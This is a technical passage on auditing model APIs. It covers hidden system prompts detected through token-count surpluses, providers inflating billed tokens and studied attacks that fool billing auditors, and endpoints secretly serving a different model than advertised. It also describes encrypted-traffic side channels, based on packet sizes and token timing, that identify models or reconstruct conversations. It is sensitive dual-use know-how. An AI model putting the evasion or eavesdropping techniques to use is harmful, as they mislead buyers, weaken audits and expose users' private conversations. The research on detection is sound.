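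One Kimi K2.5 endpoint reported 19 more tokens than its peers, both on a short question and on a longer message. When Parikh added a one-line system prompt, the surplus fell to one token. The provider probably inserts a default system prompt only when the customer sends none. Removing the default prompt did not make the endpoint answer like its peers. They reasoned before every reply, while this endpoint typically wrote three tokens and stopped. With reasoning switched off, the peers gave much the same answers as this endpoint, so a different reasoning setting probably caused the difference in answers.

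At two other endpoints, the surplus did not depend on the caller's system prompt, which suggests that the provider adds text regardless. One sold Mistral Small 3.2 and always charged 12 extra tokens. The other sold DeepSeek V4 Flash and charged 79 extra, as did two more DeepSeek endpoints that passed the one-word test.

In the DeepSeek case, the output counts were more revealing than the input counts. The suspect endpoint used between 2,100 and 3,800 reasoning tokens on simple questions, while one of the other endpoints with the same 79-token input surplus used between 42 and 485. In its reasoning, the model also listed an instruction describing it as a Google model and considered whether it could call itself Gemma. Yet its input counts matched those of DeepSeek's tokenizer plus 79, and its final replies named DeepSeek. Parikh thinks the evidence points away from the advertised weights but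 could not establish what the provider was running. The shared surplus does not prove that the endpoints added the same prefix, since two different texts can both be 79 tokens long.

Some developers add far more text to the prompts for their own models than resellers do. The service counted 1,247 input tokens for a one-line question to Grok 4.7, 1,235 more than for GPT-4o, and Parikh found the same difference on every message he sent. From the second call on, 1,152 of the tokens came from the cache, so at least that much of the prefix is identical each time, though its content is unknown. The same question came to 211 tokens on Grok 4.5 and 4.6, 243 on Writer's Palmyra X5 and 181 on MiniMax M3. On Kimi K3 the count varied between 90 and 93, which suggests that its overhead is not quite constant. All these requests went through OpenRouter, so Parikh cannot rule out that the marketplace added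 some of the text.

A large prefix like this complicates comparisons of raw counts but doesn't affect Chen's score, which ignores any constant. The prefix can also be a clue to the model's identity. If an anonymous endpoint reported exactly 1,235 tokens more than expected on every message, that would be a reason to compare it with Grok 4.7, though the developer could change the prefix at any time.

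Wang and colleagues used the developer's official template as the standard and ran it on their own computers. OpenRouter listed 358 endpoints at the time, but for many of them the tokenizer was not public or the template did not load properly, which left 75 chat endpoints for openly published models. They sent each endpoint four short messages, three times each: an empty message, a single character, a single character with an empty system prompt, and a passage of about 20 tokens for the model to continue. They then subtracted their local token count from the one the provider reported.

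At 33 of the 75 endpoints (44%), the two counts did not match on the single character or the 20-token passage, the two messages that most resemble real use. These mismatches do not show that 44% of the endpoints had hidden prompts, because only nine showed the constant positive difference that Wang and colleagues regard as a sign of added text. At others, the count was lower than the official template gives, changed from call to call, or differed between messages without a fixed pattern.

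Among the nine, Llama 3.2 3B had the largest surplus at 25 tokens, followed by Mixtral 8x22B with 12, Gemma 3n with 7 and Hunyuan A13B with 6. The other five had a surplus of one token, which is too little for an instruction and more easily explained by a stray marker or line break in the template. One token can still matter to other kinds of audit. When Wang and colleagues tried Gao's test on five unaltered models, a system prompt of a single space made it reject three of them.

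The largest surplus may come from Meta's official template rather than a secret prompt. For Llama 3.1 and later versions, the template inserts a short block with the model's knowledge cutoff and the current date. Wang and colleagues removed this block from their local count because providers may legitimately leave it out, so a provider that kept it would show a surplus. The two date lines and their surrounding markers come to roughly 25 tokens, which is also the surplus Parikh found at three endpoints for Llama 3.3, a model of the same generation. The template may therefore explain the surplus at those endpoints too.

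Templates also change after release. The makers of GLM-5.3-Flash posted a notice on its Hugging Face page, *chat template update*, asking anybody who had downloaded the model before 00:30 Beijing time on 27 August 2026 to fetch the template again. The cutoff was within hours of the release. If the change altered the template's length, a provider that missed the notice would report different counts from one that followed it, even with identical weights and no bad intent.

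### What equal counts cannot separate

The Mistral Small 3.2 endpoint with the 12 extra tokens belongs to Mistral itself. Its answers most resembled those of Mistral Small 2603, a later release, which raised the possibility that the company was serving the newer model under the older name. Token counts could not settle the question because the two models share a tokenizer and a template. On the three messages from the Maverick investigation, the endpoint reported 21, 45 and 26 tokens, the same counts that Mistral's own service gives for both models. Testing more texts would not have helped. The counts are equally consistent with the 12-token prefix shifting the answers of the genuine older model, and Parikh left the case unresolved.

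The same limit applied to Ox Alpha while its maker was still unknown. SiliconANGLE's *Nobody knows who built AI coding model Ox Alpha* (2026) describes a browser tool by a developer known as unclecode that sends nine probes to an endpoint and compares the responses with those of known models. Ox Alpha matched GLM-5.3 on six probes, including all four that measured token counts after correction for overhead. No other laboratory's best candidate matched more than two of those four. Unclecode wrote that such matches "prove shared infrastructure, not identity". This caution was justified, because the counts would presumably have fitted GLM-5.2 just as well. Ox Alpha turned out to be GLM-5.3 Flash, which had a perfect score against GLM-5.2 in Chen's study.

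Other testers thought Ox Alpha's tokenizer was cl100k_base, which OpenAI made for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Alibaba extended cl100k_base for Qwen, so there is some precedent for its use in a Chinese model, though SiliconANGLE remarks that it would be odd. With only four counts, testers could also easily mistake one tokenizer for another.

Token counts can also separate models from the same family. Claude Opus 4.7 has a new tokenizer, and according to Anthropic's announcement, which Willison quotes, the same input produces 1 to 1.35 times as many tokens as before, depending on the type of content. The differences from Opus 4.6 would therefore vary from text to text, and the score would drop.

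A service can also add text that it doesn't bill for. Parikh asked several models for today's date, which a model cannot know unless someone supplies it. GPT-5, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.5 gave the correct date both times, and each request was billed as 11 input tokens. Requests to GPT-5.6 and the GPT-6 models were also billed as 11, but those models did not know the date. Muse Spark 1.3 knew it, and its request was billed as 12. The five models that knew the date must receive it through unbilled text or some other channel, so the billed count is only the minimum amount of context that a service might have added.

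### Missing, rewritten and inflated counts

All of this requires a usage record. According to OpenRouter's documentation, every response includes one, but Chen received 157 replies without an input token count, all in the holdout half of the study, where another 189 requests failed. One Gemini model answered every request but never included an input count. For other models, requests failed because the account hit per-minute limits, as with Claude Haiku 4.5 and GLM-5.3, or because no available endpoint met its privacy settings.

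These failures affected about 16% of the 2,160 holdout calls but eliminated half the pairs, because both endpoints in a pair must respond reliably in all three rounds. A different account, or a direct contract with each developer, might have avoided many of the losses. Because of the rate limits, the method is least dependable when a buyer tests a popular model through a new account.

Usage records often pass through other software before reaching the caller. LiteLLM, a gateway program that gives applications a single interface to many providers, returns usage records in one common format for all of them, according to LiteLLM's *Usage*. The gateway therefore writes the record the caller reads, even when it copies the numbers faithfully. OpenRouter went further in 2025, when OpenAI asked it to host an unreleased model anonymously. An employee quoted by Roo Code recalls that the team had about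 24 hours to disguise the source and changed the format of error messages and the identifiers attached to replies. Users still noticed differences in tokenization and in the form of tool calls. The account, which comes from a company blog, does not mention any change to the token counts, but a gateway could also change them.

Providers have a financial motive to inflate output counts in particular. *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2025) explains how a provider could do this without changing the answer. Most strings can be split into tokens in several ways. If a model generates " Morocco" as a single token, the provider can report it as " Mor", "oc" and "co" and charge for three. A customer who sees only the text cannot tell which tokens the model generated.

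Artola Velasco and colleagues propose detecting overcounting with an outside auditor who knows the probabilities that the model assigns to each possible next token. For every answer, the auditor estimates how many tokens the model would use on average to write that exact string, and subtracts this from the reported number to get a difference, E. The auditor keeps a running figure that starts at 1 and multiplies it by 1 + λE after each answer, where λ sets how much weight the evidence gets. E averages zero for an honest provider, so the figure doesn't tend to grow unless the provider overcounts. The auditor raises the alarm when the figure exceeds 20, which has at most a 5% chance of happening with an honest provider. In experiments with Llama, Gemma and Ministral models, this method detected several kinds of overcounting within about 70 answers. However, it requires the probabilities of the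 model that the provider is actually running, so it assumes the auditor already knows which model that is, which a buyer may want to find out.

*Token Inflation* (2026) casts doubt on whether such audits work against a provider that knows about them. It reports attacks on three auditing schemes. Against a statistical auditor based on the same kind of running figure, a provider could mix overcounts with undercounts and inflate the total by 50.85% without detection, even when the auditor saw the model's full reasoning. Against another scheme, which checks hidden reasoning, a provider could inflate counts by an average of 1,469% by inventing or reusing reasoning blocks. All three schemes are vulnerable because the auditor relies on evidence that the provider supplies.

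A provider can overcharge while reporting an accurate token count. *The More It Says, the More You Pay* (2026) considers providers that induce a model to write longer answers, for instance through hidden instructions or changes to how it generates text. The customer gets the advertised model and is billed for the tokens it generated, so checking the model's identity and the token count does not reveal the problem. The paper advises auditors to treat a positive result as a reason to investigate further, not as proof of misconduct, because an unsupported accusation can damage an honest company.

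A provider that secretly substitutes one model for another can fake the input token count more easily than the output count. If it runs Gemma and sells it as Maverick, it can count each message with Meta's published tokenizer, add the length of Maverick's template, and report the sum, losing a few tokens of revenue per request. Chen acknowledges that a gateway could imitate another model's counts this way, and tested only endpoints that he assumed had not tried. The output is harder to disguise because a caller who limits the length of an answer can see where the real tokenizer breaks a word or number, and those breaks have to agree with the billed counts.

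## Packet sizes in encrypted streams

The tests described so far need the answer's text or its usage record, which a network observer doesn't have. But the observer can see the size of every encrypted packet, and when a message carries a single token, that size reveals the token's length.

### From packet size to token length

A sample stream in Ollama's *Streaming* documentation page shows how simple the calculation is. Ollama is software that runs open models on a user's own computer. In the sample, Google's Gemma 4 answers "That's a fantastic question!" in seven messages. Each message wraps one token in a frame made up of the model's name, the time and a few field labels. The frame is 88 characters long in the first six messages.

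| Token | Length of message | Length minus 88 |
|---|---|---|
| "That" | 92 | 4 |
| "'" | 89 | 1 |
| "s" | 89 | 1 |
| " a" | 90 | 2 |
| " fantastic" | 98 | 10 |
| " question" | 97 | 9 |

The space before a word counts because tokenizers usually attach it to the word. The seventh message, which holds the exclamation mark, has a longer frame because it also gives the reason for stopping. It is 111 characters long, so subtracting 88 would give 23 when the right answer is 1. On a network, every message would also gain a few bytes for encryption and transport, which the observer can add to the 88. In general,

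token length = packet size − h,

where h is everything in the packet except the token.

Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues (2024) described this leak in *What Was Your Prompt?* and named it the token-length side channel. They explain that an observer can find h by using the service as an ordinary customer and inspecting the packets, or by assuming that the smallest packet holds a one-character token. Some services at the time, including ChatGPT, sent the whole answer so far in every message, so the length of each new token was the difference in length between consecutive messages. Many vendors had the leak until Weiss and colleagues told them about it.

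They wanted to recover the content of conversations, so they trained a language model to turn sequences of token lengths into likely text. With it they reconstructed 27% of an assistant's answers and inferred the topic of 53%. They already knew which service had produced the traffic, so these figures do not measure how well token lengths identify a model.

The subtraction gives a length in bytes, which equals the number of characters only for plain English text. A Chinese character usually takes three bytes. If a packet holds several tokens, the observer gets only their combined length. *NETECHO* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025), another study of recovering conversations, gives an example from DeepSeek's programming interface. Each token's frame there takes 264 bytes, so a packet of 804 bytes must contain three frames, which leaves 12 bytes for the three tokens.

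### Why the sizes differ between models

The tokenizer affects the sizes because it decides where one message ends and the next begins. According to Zhang and colleagues, DeepSeek's tokenizer cuts "severability" into pieces of five and seven characters, while the GPT tokenizer cuts it into pieces of two, three and seven. An API caller who knows the word can compare these cuts directly. A network observer does not know the word, and many other words and phrases could produce the lengths 2, 3 and 7. The observer therefore has to rely on averages over a long answer, where a tokenizer that cuts words more finely produces more tokens and shorter ones.

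Models given the same question also differ in how long their answers are, how they format them and what they refuse. A numbered list, for example, contains many very short tokens for the numerals and line breaks. Each model's patterns are fairly repeatable. When Zhang and colleagues sent the same question to a GPT model twice, the two sequences of lengths lined up well because the answers were similar.

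The rest of the message comes from the server's software and depends only partly on the model. Many companies copy the format documented in OpenAI's *Chat Completions streaming events*, in which every message contains an identifier, a creation time, an object type and the model's name. If the customer asks for token counts, every message also has a usage field, which is empty until the last one. Because the name is in every message, its length affects the size of each one. If the Ollama sample had come from a model called "llama3.2" instead of "gemma4", all seven messages would have been two bytes longer. Anthropic's format gives the name only in the opening event, so the name does not affect the size of later messages.

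A single developer can also use different frames for the same kind of model. Zhang and colleagues measured 102 bytes of fixed material per packet in DeepSeek's web chatbot and 264 per token in its programming interface. In their recordings, 98% of packets from OpenAI's interface held two tokens, while DeepSeek's usually held one to three. An observer could use such differences to tell the two services apart without learning anything about the models behind them.

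### A benchmark with ten models

Pouryousef and colleagues tested in September 2026 whether an observer could use this information to identify the model. They ran ten open models with roughly 3 to 15 billion parameters on their own server, which sent each piece of decoded text as a separate message. They used 60 prompts, ten in each of six categories: summaries, code, mathematics, logic puzzles, technical explanations and adversarial requests. One prompt was "Implement binary search in Python". Each model received each prompt in 100 separate sessions, making 60,000 sessions in total.

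The researchers computed 176 statistics from the packets of each session. They dropped eight that never varied and used the other 168 to train a random forest, a classifier made of many decision trees that vote on the answer. A classifier can do well by recognising particular prompts, so they tested it only on prompts it had not been trained on. They divided the 60 prompts into five groups of 12, trained on four groups and tested on the fifth, and repeated this until every group had served as the test.

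Their main result is a balanced accuracy of 97.7%. Balanced accuracy is the share of each model's sessions that the classifier attributes correctly, averaged over all the models. Guessing among ten models would score 10%.

Pouryousef and colleagues also report an accuracy of 95.67%, from their comparison of different kinds of statistics. That comparison used only one session for each pairing of a model with a prompt, and the classifier got 574 of the 600 sessions right. The paper gives 97.7% only in its abstract and introduction and does not describe the run behind it. The run most likely used more of the 100 repetitions, which would show the classifier how much a model's traffic varies between sessions. It may also have used different statistics, since the classifier reached 97.33% on the 600 sessions after the 12 statistics about data rate were removed.

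### Bursts and bits

To find out which of the 168 statistics mattered, they sorted them into six families. They then trained the classifier on each family alone, and again with that family left out.

| Family | Number of statistics | Accuracy with this family alone | Accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bursts | 75 | 94.17% | 86.33% |
| Packet sizes | 21 | 87.83% | 95.83% |
| Timing | 28 | 66.50% | 95.67% |
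| Order of packets | 22 | 48.00% | 95.83% |
| Data rate | 12 | 47.83% | 97.33% |
| Total volume and direction | 10 | 30.17% | 96.33% |

Statistics on bursts, the unbroken runs of packets in one direction, identified the model almost as well as all 168 statistics together. They were also the only family whose removal lowered the accuracy, by 9.33 percentage points. Comparing the scores of single families is not entirely fair, because there are 75 burst statistics and only 10 for volume and direction. The accuracy without a family is a better measure of what only that family contributes. Timing alone scored 66.5%, and the next section covers the research on intervals between tokens.

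Accuracy also depends on the classifier, and a better one might extract more from the same packets. Pouryousef and colleagues therefore estimated how much information the packets contain, whatever method an observer uses. They measured it in bits, where one bit settles a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers. Choosing among ten equally likely models takes log₂ 10 = 3.32 bits. The mutual information between the traffic X and the model M is the part of this uncertainty that the traffic removes:

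I(X; M) = H(M) − H(M | X)

Here H(M) is the uncertainty before the observer sees any traffic, and H(M | X) is the uncertainty left afterwards.

This analysis used 59 statistics, all drawn from the server's packets. Identifying one of ten models takes 3.32 bits of information. The number of bytes in each burst supplied 3.02 bits, the intervals between packets 1.68, and the data rate 1.25. By Fano's inequality, the 0.30 bits of uncertainty left by the burst sizes limit accuracy to about 97%. The random forest reached 86.85% accuracy with the burst sizes alone, but only 23.08% with the total volume of the answer.

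The estimate treats the statistics as independent of one another once the model is fixed. Pouryousef and colleagues removed near-duplicates first, but the estimate may still count the same evidence twice where statistics are related, which would make 3.02 too high.

In this analysis, the sizes of individual packets from the server identified the model only 23.35% of the time. The packet-size family in the table did far better, but it drew on traffic in both directions and included statistics that the later analysis would have discarded as near-duplicates. The comparison still suggests that token lengths contributed little to the identification, at least when reduced to averages and similar summaries. A method that kept the lengths in order might get more information from them, but the benchmark did not test one.

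### Reworded prompts, temperature and more models

Pouryousef and colleagues next trained the classifier on ordinary traffic and tested it on traffic under altered conditions. Baseline accuracy was 93.2%, lower than the other figures partly because they divided the prompts into four groups here, leaving 45 for training instead of 48. When they added instructions before and after each prompt, accuracy fell to 69.5%.

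They also varied the temperature, which controls how random the choice of each token is. Accuracy was 75.0% at 0.3, 88.8% at 0.5 and 80.0% at 1.5. These results are all far above the 10% expected from guessing but far below the headline accuracy.

An eavesdropper on a shopping assistant would face something like the reworded prompts, because the developer adds hidden instructions. An eavesdropper who had trained only on plain questions should therefore expect results closer to 69.5% than to 97.7%, even if all other conditions were the same as in the laboratory. Training on traffic with many different instructions would probably recover some of the loss, but the benchmark does not measure how much.

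Adding more candidate models reduced accuracy less. With ten further models included, accuracy fell from 98.5% with five candidates to 92.2% with twenty, while the accuracy of random guessing fell from 20% to 5%. Accuracy with a simpler set of 35 statistics, based on overall timing and packet sizes, fell from 76.0% to 48.8% over the same range, so the choice of statistics mattered more as the list grew. Twenty candidates is still a short list compared with the hundreds of endpoints on OpenRouter.

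### What the classifier recognised

The classifier could distinguish between models with the same architecture. Qwen3-14B-Base and MegaScience-Qwen3-14B share one, but the second had further training in scientific reasoning. The classifier correctly identified every session with the first and 96.7% of the sessions with the second. Most of its mistakes involved two models with different architectures, Phi-4-Mini-Reasoning and LLMTwin-Llama-3.1-8B. Pouryousef and colleagues conclude that the traffic identifies a "deployed LLM serving system", meaning the model together with its further training, its tokenizer and the software that runs it.

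That conclusion does not establish how much the model contributed. The smallest burst from the server had an interquartile range of zero for every model, so at least the middle half of the sessions with a given model had the same value. The ten models had eight different values among them.

This one number could account for most of the burst result. If it never varied within a model, then with eight values for ten models, either two pairs of models would share a value or three models would share one. The number would then provide between 2.85 and 2.92 bits, almost as much as the 3.02 bits from all the burst sizes together. An observer who looked up the number in a list and guessed whenever models shared a value would be right 80% of the time, not far below the 86.85% that the classifier reached using every burst size.

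The smallest burst is also unlikely to be part of the answer. A client has little to send while an answer streams in, so the answer should form one long burst or a few, and their sizes would change with the text. A burst that stays the same size across prompts is more probably a short message about something else. Pouryousef and colleagues suggest that it reflects records the server uses to manage, end or describe the stream, and they do not claim that it comes from the model's architecture.

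The model's name is one possible source. The server ran ten models with the same software. A message containing the name would differ in length between models and stay the same length for any one model, which is the pattern they found. The names in the paper have eight different lengths, from 10 characters for XtraGPT-3B to 25 for AceReason-Nemotron-1.1-7B. Phi-4-Mini-Reasoning and LLMTwin-Llama-3.1-8B, the pair the classifier confused most often, both have 20 characters.

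This explanation is an inference from the list of names, and the paper neither proposes nor tests it. There is some evidence against it, because Typhoon2-8B-Instruct also has 20 characters and the paper does not mention it among the common confusions, although other statistics may have set it apart. The server may also have put the developer's name before the model's, as Hugging Face does, which would change the lengths. Another fixed field could produce the same pattern. Anyone with a similar server could test the explanation by giving all ten models the same name and repeating the experiment.

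The stress tests show that a fixed field cannot fully explain the classifier's accuracy. A name has the same length whatever the prompt or temperature, so a classifier that relied on it alone would have stayed as accurate when either changed. The drop to 69.5% means that many of the decision trees depended on statistics that change with the answer. The fixed field may still account for some of the remaining accuracy, but the published results do not show how much.

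Pouryousef and colleagues dealt with a comparable shortcut in another part of the study, where they tried to infer a prompt's category. The request packets alone gave 51.68% accuracy, against 16.67% for guessing, because some categories have much longer prompts than others. They therefore repeated the test with only the server's packets. The corresponding check for model identification would be to remove the fixed fields, but they report no such test.

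The name in a message reveals only what the server calls the model. That may be enough for an eavesdropper, since most services presumably label their models correctly, and an observer who knows a service's message format could work out the length of the name from the frame. It would not help a buyer who suspects a substitution, because a provider that sold Gemma 4 as Llama 4 Maverick would put Maverick's name in every message, and the packets would have the size expected for that name. The provider could also remove the signal without any overhead by giving all its models names of equal length, whereas hiding the length and rhythm of the answers requires padding or grouping.

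### From the laboratory to a commercial service

The benchmark gave the observer several advantages that a real one may lack. The recordings came from the client's end of the connection, where few packets arrived late or twice. The observer could tell exactly where each exchange began and ended, and the true model was always on the list of candidates.

Pouryousef and colleagues also do not report training the classifier on one server and testing it on another. If the traffic pattern depends on the whole serving system, a classifier trained on one company's servers may not recognize the same model at another company. An observer would then need sample traffic from the particular service. Anyone who can buy access can collect it, but would have to do so again whenever the provider changed its software.

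The laboratory test was harder than real conditions in one respect. All ten models ran on one server with the same software, so the classifier could not use the differences between companies that would help an ordinary observer. An observer who knew the company from its internet address would only need to tell apart the models that company offers, but those are often versions of one family that share a tokenizer and a style of answering. The pair built on Qwen3-14B is the closest example in the benchmark, and one pair is too few to show how well the method would work on a company's full range.

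*Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), a study of how companies can find AI agents that employees run without permission, cites the 97.7% figure but also describes the method's drawbacks. A company would need a place on the network to record the traffic and a separate trained classifier for each agent and each provider. The answer would be only probable and would not show which program or employee made the connection. The study also objects that this kind of analysis can reveal the topics of people's conversations, which a company has no reason to examine when enforcing its policies.

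## The time between tokens

Anyone who receives a streamed answer can measure its timing as well as its size. *Mirage* (2026), a paper on timing leaks in language model services, divides the wait into the time to first token, which is mostly queueing and prompt processing, and the inter-token time, which mostly depends on how fast the model generates text. A 300-token answer has one time to first token and 299 inter-token times, so an observer can average out much of the noise in the inter-token times from a single reply.

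### How fast a chip can produce a token

To produce one token, a chip has to read the model's weights from its memory, and for the next token it has to read them all again. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ForgeMegakernel*, explain that this reading, more than the arithmetic, sets the pace when a chip serves only a few people at once. That gives a simple lower bound:

shortest time per token = bytes of weights read per token ÷ memory bandwidth

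Memory bandwidth is the rate at which the chip can read its memory. Li and colleagues use 3,350 gigabytes (GB) per second for the H100, a widely used data-centre chip made by NVIDIA. This matches NVIDIA's specification for the standard SXM version. NVIDIA lists 3,900 GB per second for the NVL version.

A model with 8 billion parameters stored at 16 bits (two bytes) each has 16 GB of weights. One H100 can read at most 3,350 GB per second, so it needs at least 4.8 milliseconds (ms) per token to read them. A model with 70 billion parameters stored at 8 bits each has 70 GB of weights. One H100 would need at least 20.9 ms per token, but four chips that each read a quarter of the weights at the same time would need only 5.2 ms.

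| Parameters | Number format | H100 chips | Weights | Combined bandwidth | Shortest time per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 16 bits | 1 | 16 GB | 3,350 GB/s | 4.8 ms |
| 8 billion | 8 bits | 1 | 8 GB | 3,350 GB/s | 2.4 ms |
| 70 billion | 8 bits | 1 | 70 GB | 3,350 GB/s | 20.9 ms |
| 70 billion | 8 bits | 4 | 70 GB | 13,400 GB/s | 5.2 ms |

The larger model has almost nine times as many parameters, but its lower bound when run on four chips is only 9% higher than the smaller model's on one. An observer who measures about 5 ms per token therefore can't tell which of the two is answering without knowing how many chips the provider uses and in what format it stores the weights. Providers seldom publish the number of chips.

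The four-chip figure assumes that the provider splits every layer across all the chips. If each chip instead held a quarter of the layers, the chips would work on a token one after another and the bound would return to 20.9 ms. The figure also leaves out the time the chips spend exchanging results. A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only a small part of its weights, so it can be very large in total and still have a short lower bound.

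### Context, load and software

The chip also has to read a record of the conversation so far. At each layer the model stores some numbers for every earlier token, known as the key-value cache, and ordinary models read the whole cache again for each new token. For one conversation, the formula that Li and colleagues give for its size comes to

cache bytes = 2 × layers × hidden size × r × tokens of context × bytes per number

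The hidden size is how many numbers the model uses to represent each token. The factor r is below 1 in models whose attention heads, the parts that draw on earlier text, share cache entries.

Llama 3 8B has 32 layers, a hidden size of 4,096 and an r of one quarter, so at 16 bits its cache takes 131,072 bytes per token of context. A conversation of 8,000 tokens adds about 1 GB of reading and 0.3 ms to the bound, which is easy to miss. At roughly 120,000 tokens the cache is as large as the weights, and the bound doubles. About 11,000 tokens of context would add 0.4 ms to the smaller model's bound in the example above, so a long document in the prompt would be enough to close the gap between the two models.

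Not every model slows down this way. *ParaTTT* (2026) timed several designs on prompts of 1,000 to 128,000 tokens. With ordinary attention, the time per token grew in proportion to the context. Recurrent models, which compress earlier text into a fixed-size memory, took the same time per token at every length. Many recent open models fall in between. *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026) describes how models from DeepSeek, Zhipu, Alibaba and MiniMax select a subset of the earlier tokens at each step. Their time per token still grows with the context because they scan a compact index of it, but it grows more slowly. A caller who can vary the prompt length can therefore learn something about a model's architecture from how its time per token changes.

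Load also affects the time between tokens. A chip that serves several conversations in one batch reads the weights once for all of them but needs a separate cache for each. If Llama 3 8B shared its H100 among 32 conversations of 2,000 tokens, the caches would add 8.4 GB and raise the minimum time between tokens from 4.8 to 7.3 ms. A caller would see the same model run about 50% faster late at night because fewer people were using it.

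Real services are slower than the bound, and how much slower depends on their software. Li and colleagues used AI coding agents to write a specialised program for each model, and these programs reached 50.5% to 85.9% of the chip's bandwidth. In the 8-billion-parameter example, that would mean 5.6 to 9.5 ms per token. SGLang, a popular serving program, took 1.21 times as long as the specialised programs on average. Part of the difference is start-up time, since ordinary serving software launches 280 to 448 small programs on the chip for every token.

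These costs can hide a model's size almost completely. When *ParaTTT* timed models of two sizes on an AMD chip, one conversation at a time, they ran at nearly the same speed because launching the programs took most of the time. *CAST* (2026), a paper on faster generation, shows this more clearly. It reports 24.7 ms for one pass through Qwen3-8B on an H100 SXM, and 23.9 ms for Qwen3-4B, which is half the size. On an H100 NVL, Qwen3-8B took 14.7 ms. The NVL has only 16% more bandwidth than the SXM, so most of that difference must have another cause, probably the software. Someone timing these machines from outside could easily distinguish the two set-ups but would struggle to distinguish the two models.

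### Recognising a service by its rhythm

An observer can identify a model without understanding any of this, using only recordings of known models, if the unknown traffic comes from one of the same services. *LLMs Have Rhythm* (Alhazbi, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) tested how well this works.

They began with 16 small open models from Google, IBM, Meta, Microsoft and Mistral, with one to nine billion parameters. They ran them on one machine, using Ollama and an NVIDIA RTX 4090 graphics card, and then recorded the answers from a second machine on the same local network. They also recorded answers in Sweden from a server in Qatar. The table shows the average interval in milliseconds for five of the models, with the standard deviation in brackets. For the two network recordings, the intervals are between packets, which can hold more than one token.

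| Model | Same machine | Local network | Qatar to Sweden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 2.9 (0.4) | 3.2 (5.7) | 57 (101) |
| Llama 3 8B | 7.0 (0.6) | 7.3 (6.0) | 124 (184) |
| Granite 3 MoE 3B | 7.2 (0.2) | 7.5 (5.4) | 131 (201) |
| Gemma 7B | 7.3 (0.7) | 7.7 (7.4) | 122 (187) |
| Gemma 2 9B | 9.9 (0.7) | 10.3 (6.9) | 176 (306) |

On the same hardware and software, larger models were generally slower, and the intervals between tokens were very regular. But the intervals for Llama 3 8B, Granite 3 MoE 3B and Gemma 7B were within 0.3 ms of one another. The Granite model is a mixture of experts that uses only a fraction of its three billion parameters for each token, but it was no faster than Llama 3 8B.

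The lower bound can rule out some number formats. An RTX 4090 reads its memory at about 1,000 GB per second, so Llama 3 8B would need at least 16 ms per token at 16 bits and 8 ms at 8 bits. Alhazbi and colleagues measured 7.0 ms, which means their copy stored its weights in fewer than 8 bits. A buyer who knew a provider's hardware could use the same argument to reject a claim about number format. The argument fails if the service uses speculative decoding, which can produce several tokens in one pass.

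The local network added less than 1 ms to the average interval but made individual intervals much more irregular. Over the internet, the averages rose to between 57 and 176 ms, which Alhazbi and colleagues attribute to network conditions. Distance alone can't explain the rise, because a constant delay leaves the intervals between packets unchanged. For 15 of the 16 models, the average interval grew by a factor of 17 to 21. Most likely, something on the route, perhaps the tunnelling service that carried the traffic, put about that many tokens into each packet. The ranking of the models by speed stayed largely the same because the grouping affected them all similarly.

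A neural network trained directly on the internet recordings memorised them and did poorly on new ones, so Alhazbi and colleagues summarised the traffic first. They moved a half-second window along each recording in steps of a tenth of a second and computed 36 features at each position. Some features describe the intervals, including their average, their spread, and whether they are getting longer or shorter. Others describe how regular or bursty the traffic is. About a third use packet sizes, so the results do not reflect timing alone.

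The classifier takes 128 consecutive sets of features at a time, covering about 13 seconds of traffic. It combines a bidirectional LSTM, a neural network that reads a sequence forwards and backwards, with an attention mechanism that gives more weight to the most informative moments. On new recordings of the 16 small models over the internet, most had F1 scores above 0.85. Scores dropped to between 0.6 and 0.7 for Microsoft's Phi models, which the classifier tended to confuse with one another.

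F1 combines two kinds of error. For a given model, precision is the share of the classifier's guesses of that model that were right. Recall is the share of that model's traffic that the classifier recognised. Then

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Suppose the classifier attributes 100 stretches of traffic to Claude Opus and is right about 80 of them, while Opus produced 160 in total. Precision is 0.8, recall is 0.5 and F1 is 0.62. A weighted F1 is the average of the models' F1 scores, weighted by each model's share of the test data.

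For the main test, Alhazbi and colleagues recorded ten proprietary models through their chat websites. Three were from OpenAI, three were Claude models from Anthropic and four were from Mistral. They trained the classifier on about 50 minutes of traffic per model and then tested it on new recordings under three conditions:

| Test recordings | Weighted F1 |
|---|---|
| On a different day | 85% |
| From Sweden, after training in Qatar | 74% |
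| Through a VPN, with an exit server in Germany | 71% |

A virtual private network (VPN) sends traffic through an additional server and encrypts it again. Guessing would again score about 10%. The classifier mostly confused models from the same company, such as GPT-4 with GPT-4o. But recognising only the company and then guessing the model would score about 30%, so the classifier must have learned something about the individual models or how each company served them.

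The experiment can't distinguish between those two. Pouryousef and colleagues also warn that packet timing in their benchmark reflects serving software and packet grouping as well as generation speed.

Alhazbi and colleagues describe the rhythm as a characteristic of the model itself that persists when the day, the network or the route changes. Those changes affect the observer's side or the general conditions, and none of the tests moved a proprietary model to different chips. The only hardware change they report is for the small models, which ran about ten times slower when switched from the graphics card to the CPU. They argue that hardware seldom changes in a working service and that an observer can recalibrate when it does. That is reasonable for a company monitoring its own servers, but an outsider usually has no sign that a provider has changed its chips until the classifier begins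 to fail.

They also expected large models to be easier to tell apart than small ones, because large models need more computation. The bound gives a reason to doubt this. A provider can spread a large model over more chips until it is fast enough for customers, which narrows the range of speeds an observer sees.

They had in mind a reseller that claims to offer its own advanced model but secretly forwards requests to a company such as OpenAI. They assume that such a reseller would pass the text on at its original pace, because deliberate delays would annoy customers. If so, the method could expose the reseller, provided the classifier was trained on the real supplier's timing. The method would be less useful against a provider that replaces an advertised open model with a cheaper one on its own chips. The classifier would have no recordings of that model on that hardware, and would still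 output one of the ten names it was trained on.

Like the packet-size classifier, this one therefore needs recordings from the target service, and new ones after every significant change. All ten proprietary models in the study date from 2024 or earlier, so an observer today would have to collect new recordings.

### Deducing the structure of an unknown model

Recovering a model's structure requires a theory of how structure determines speed, but no recordings of the model under another name. Such a theory can use the formulas above, in which a model's weights grow roughly with the number of layers times the square of the hidden size, while its cache grows with the number of layers times the hidden size.

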